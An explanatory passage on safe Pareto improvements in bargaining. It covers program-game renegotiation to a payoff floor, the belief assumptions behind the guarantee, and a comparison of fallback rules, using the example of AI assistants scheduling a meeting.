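When a responder refuses an offer, both sides lose. A safe Pareto improvement makes such failures less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for players who send representatives to act for them. It changes the representatives' instructions so that every player does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could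 hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as it would have had of winning the war.

The countries may still disagree about which lottery to hold. One may want to use the true odds of victory and the other a fair coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it could reproduce the original dispute.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for agents that can read each other's decision procedures. Each agent submits a program that receives the other's code as input and then chooses an action. The program contains a default strategy, which may be as aggressive as the agent likes, and a rule for renegotiating. Two such programs proceed as follows:

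1. They work out what would happen if both played their default strategies.
2. Each lists the outcomes it would accept instead. All of them must be at least as good for both agents as the default outcome. The list may depend on the other program's renegotiation rule.
3. If the lists overlap, a selection rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, and the agents play it.
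4. If the lists do not overlap, the agents play their defaults.

In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, both get 0. If each demands its favourite slot by default, they fail to meet, but renegotiation can move them to slot 3.

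### The payoff floor

Slot 3 gives each assistant its payoff floor, which the method secures. An agent's floor is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, roughly what it would get by giving in completely. Here the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them, so each assistant's floor is 1. In the six-deal problem, A's worst efficient deal is (1, 9) and B's is (10, 1), so each agent's floor is again 1.

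To reach the floor, each agent adds to its list certain outcomes that must give it at least its floor and at least what it would otherwise have got. These outcomes may raise the other agent up to its floor, but no further. Suppose the two assistants can use lotteries and their original lists would lead to (2, 0.8). Assistant 1 adds the outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), and assistant 2 adds those from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Both lists now contain (2, 1), which raises assistant 2 to its floor without reducing assistant 1's payoff.

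The additions have to depend on the other program. If assistant 1 always added (1, 1), the selection rule might choose (1, 1) instead of (2, 0.8), and assistant 1's payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

Each agent has its own reason to add these outcomes, since nothing changes if the other agent accepts none of them, and the result is at least as good for both if it accepts some. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent never expects to lose by extending its list, and that both agents get at least their floors if both extend their lists. Because an agent may do equally well with or without the extension, they also assume that agents prefer the longer list in that case.

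Only the floor is guaranteed. Even if the agents' programs renegotiate for many rounds and must improve the outcome in every round, the final outcome may be barely above the floor. This can happen when each agent wrongly expects the other to offer it nearly everything by the last round, and so improves its own offers by only tiny amounts.

### Assumptions about beliefs

The agents need not predict each other's programs correctly or agree on what is fair. But the proof assumes that:

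- both know all the payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly;
- they commit to their programs independently, without seeing the other's choice first;
- adding outcomes that are better for both than the current selection never makes the new selection worse for either;
- each is certain that the other will not bargain harder because it has extended its list.

The last assumption is the weakest. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other agent has nothing to gain by bargaining harder, because the added outcomes can raise its payoff only as far as its floor. But an agent that no longer fears the worst outcome may make higher demands from the start. DiGiovanni writes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) that the 2024 algorithm should be reworked because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The theorem still follows from its assumptions,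 but agents may have no good reason to hold the beliefs it requires.

The proposed remedy is to offer the fallback only to an agent that would make the same demands if the offer did not exist. This requires verifying how the agent's program would have behaved in situations that never arise. DiGiovanni also distinguishes demands that don't depend on whether the other side takes part from demands that don't depend on whether the agent expects it to. An agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, yet have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. Researchers have not settled which kind of independence agents should insist on.

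Agents that cannot read each other's programs may still be able to use promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments whose violation others can detect afterwards.

### What the agents have to share

The table compares the rules when A claims Nash's solution and B claims the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

| Rule | What the agents have to share | Payoffs | Does it prevent conflict? |
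|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's procedure | The procedure, its conditions and all payoffs | Approach (8, 6) | Yes, if both name permitted solutions |
| Yudkowsky's acceptance rule | The responder must know the proposer's payoffs, and the proposer must know the rule | About (6.67, 6) on average if B makes the offer | No, about 7 per cent of offers fail |
| Renegotiation | Readable programs, all payoffs and a selection rule | At least (1, 1) | No, but it limits the cost |

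Agents can share a selection rule more easily than an idea of fairness. Under any selection rule, they can reach any outcome they agree on by listing only that outcome. They therefore have little reason to fight over which rule to use, although they still have to pick the same one.

Combining the acceptance rule with renegotiation can leave A slightly worse off than using the acceptance rule alone. Suppose A uses the acceptance rule, and whenever it refuses, the agents renegotiate to (1, 1) instead of getting 0. If A still accepts B's offer 93 per cent of the time, A expects 6.73 and B expects 6.07. Both expect more than they would without the fallback, but B now gets more than the 6 that A considers fair, so B again benefits from making the unfair offer. To deter it, A has to accept at most 92 per cent of the time. A's expected payoff then falls to 6.66, slightly less than without the fallback.
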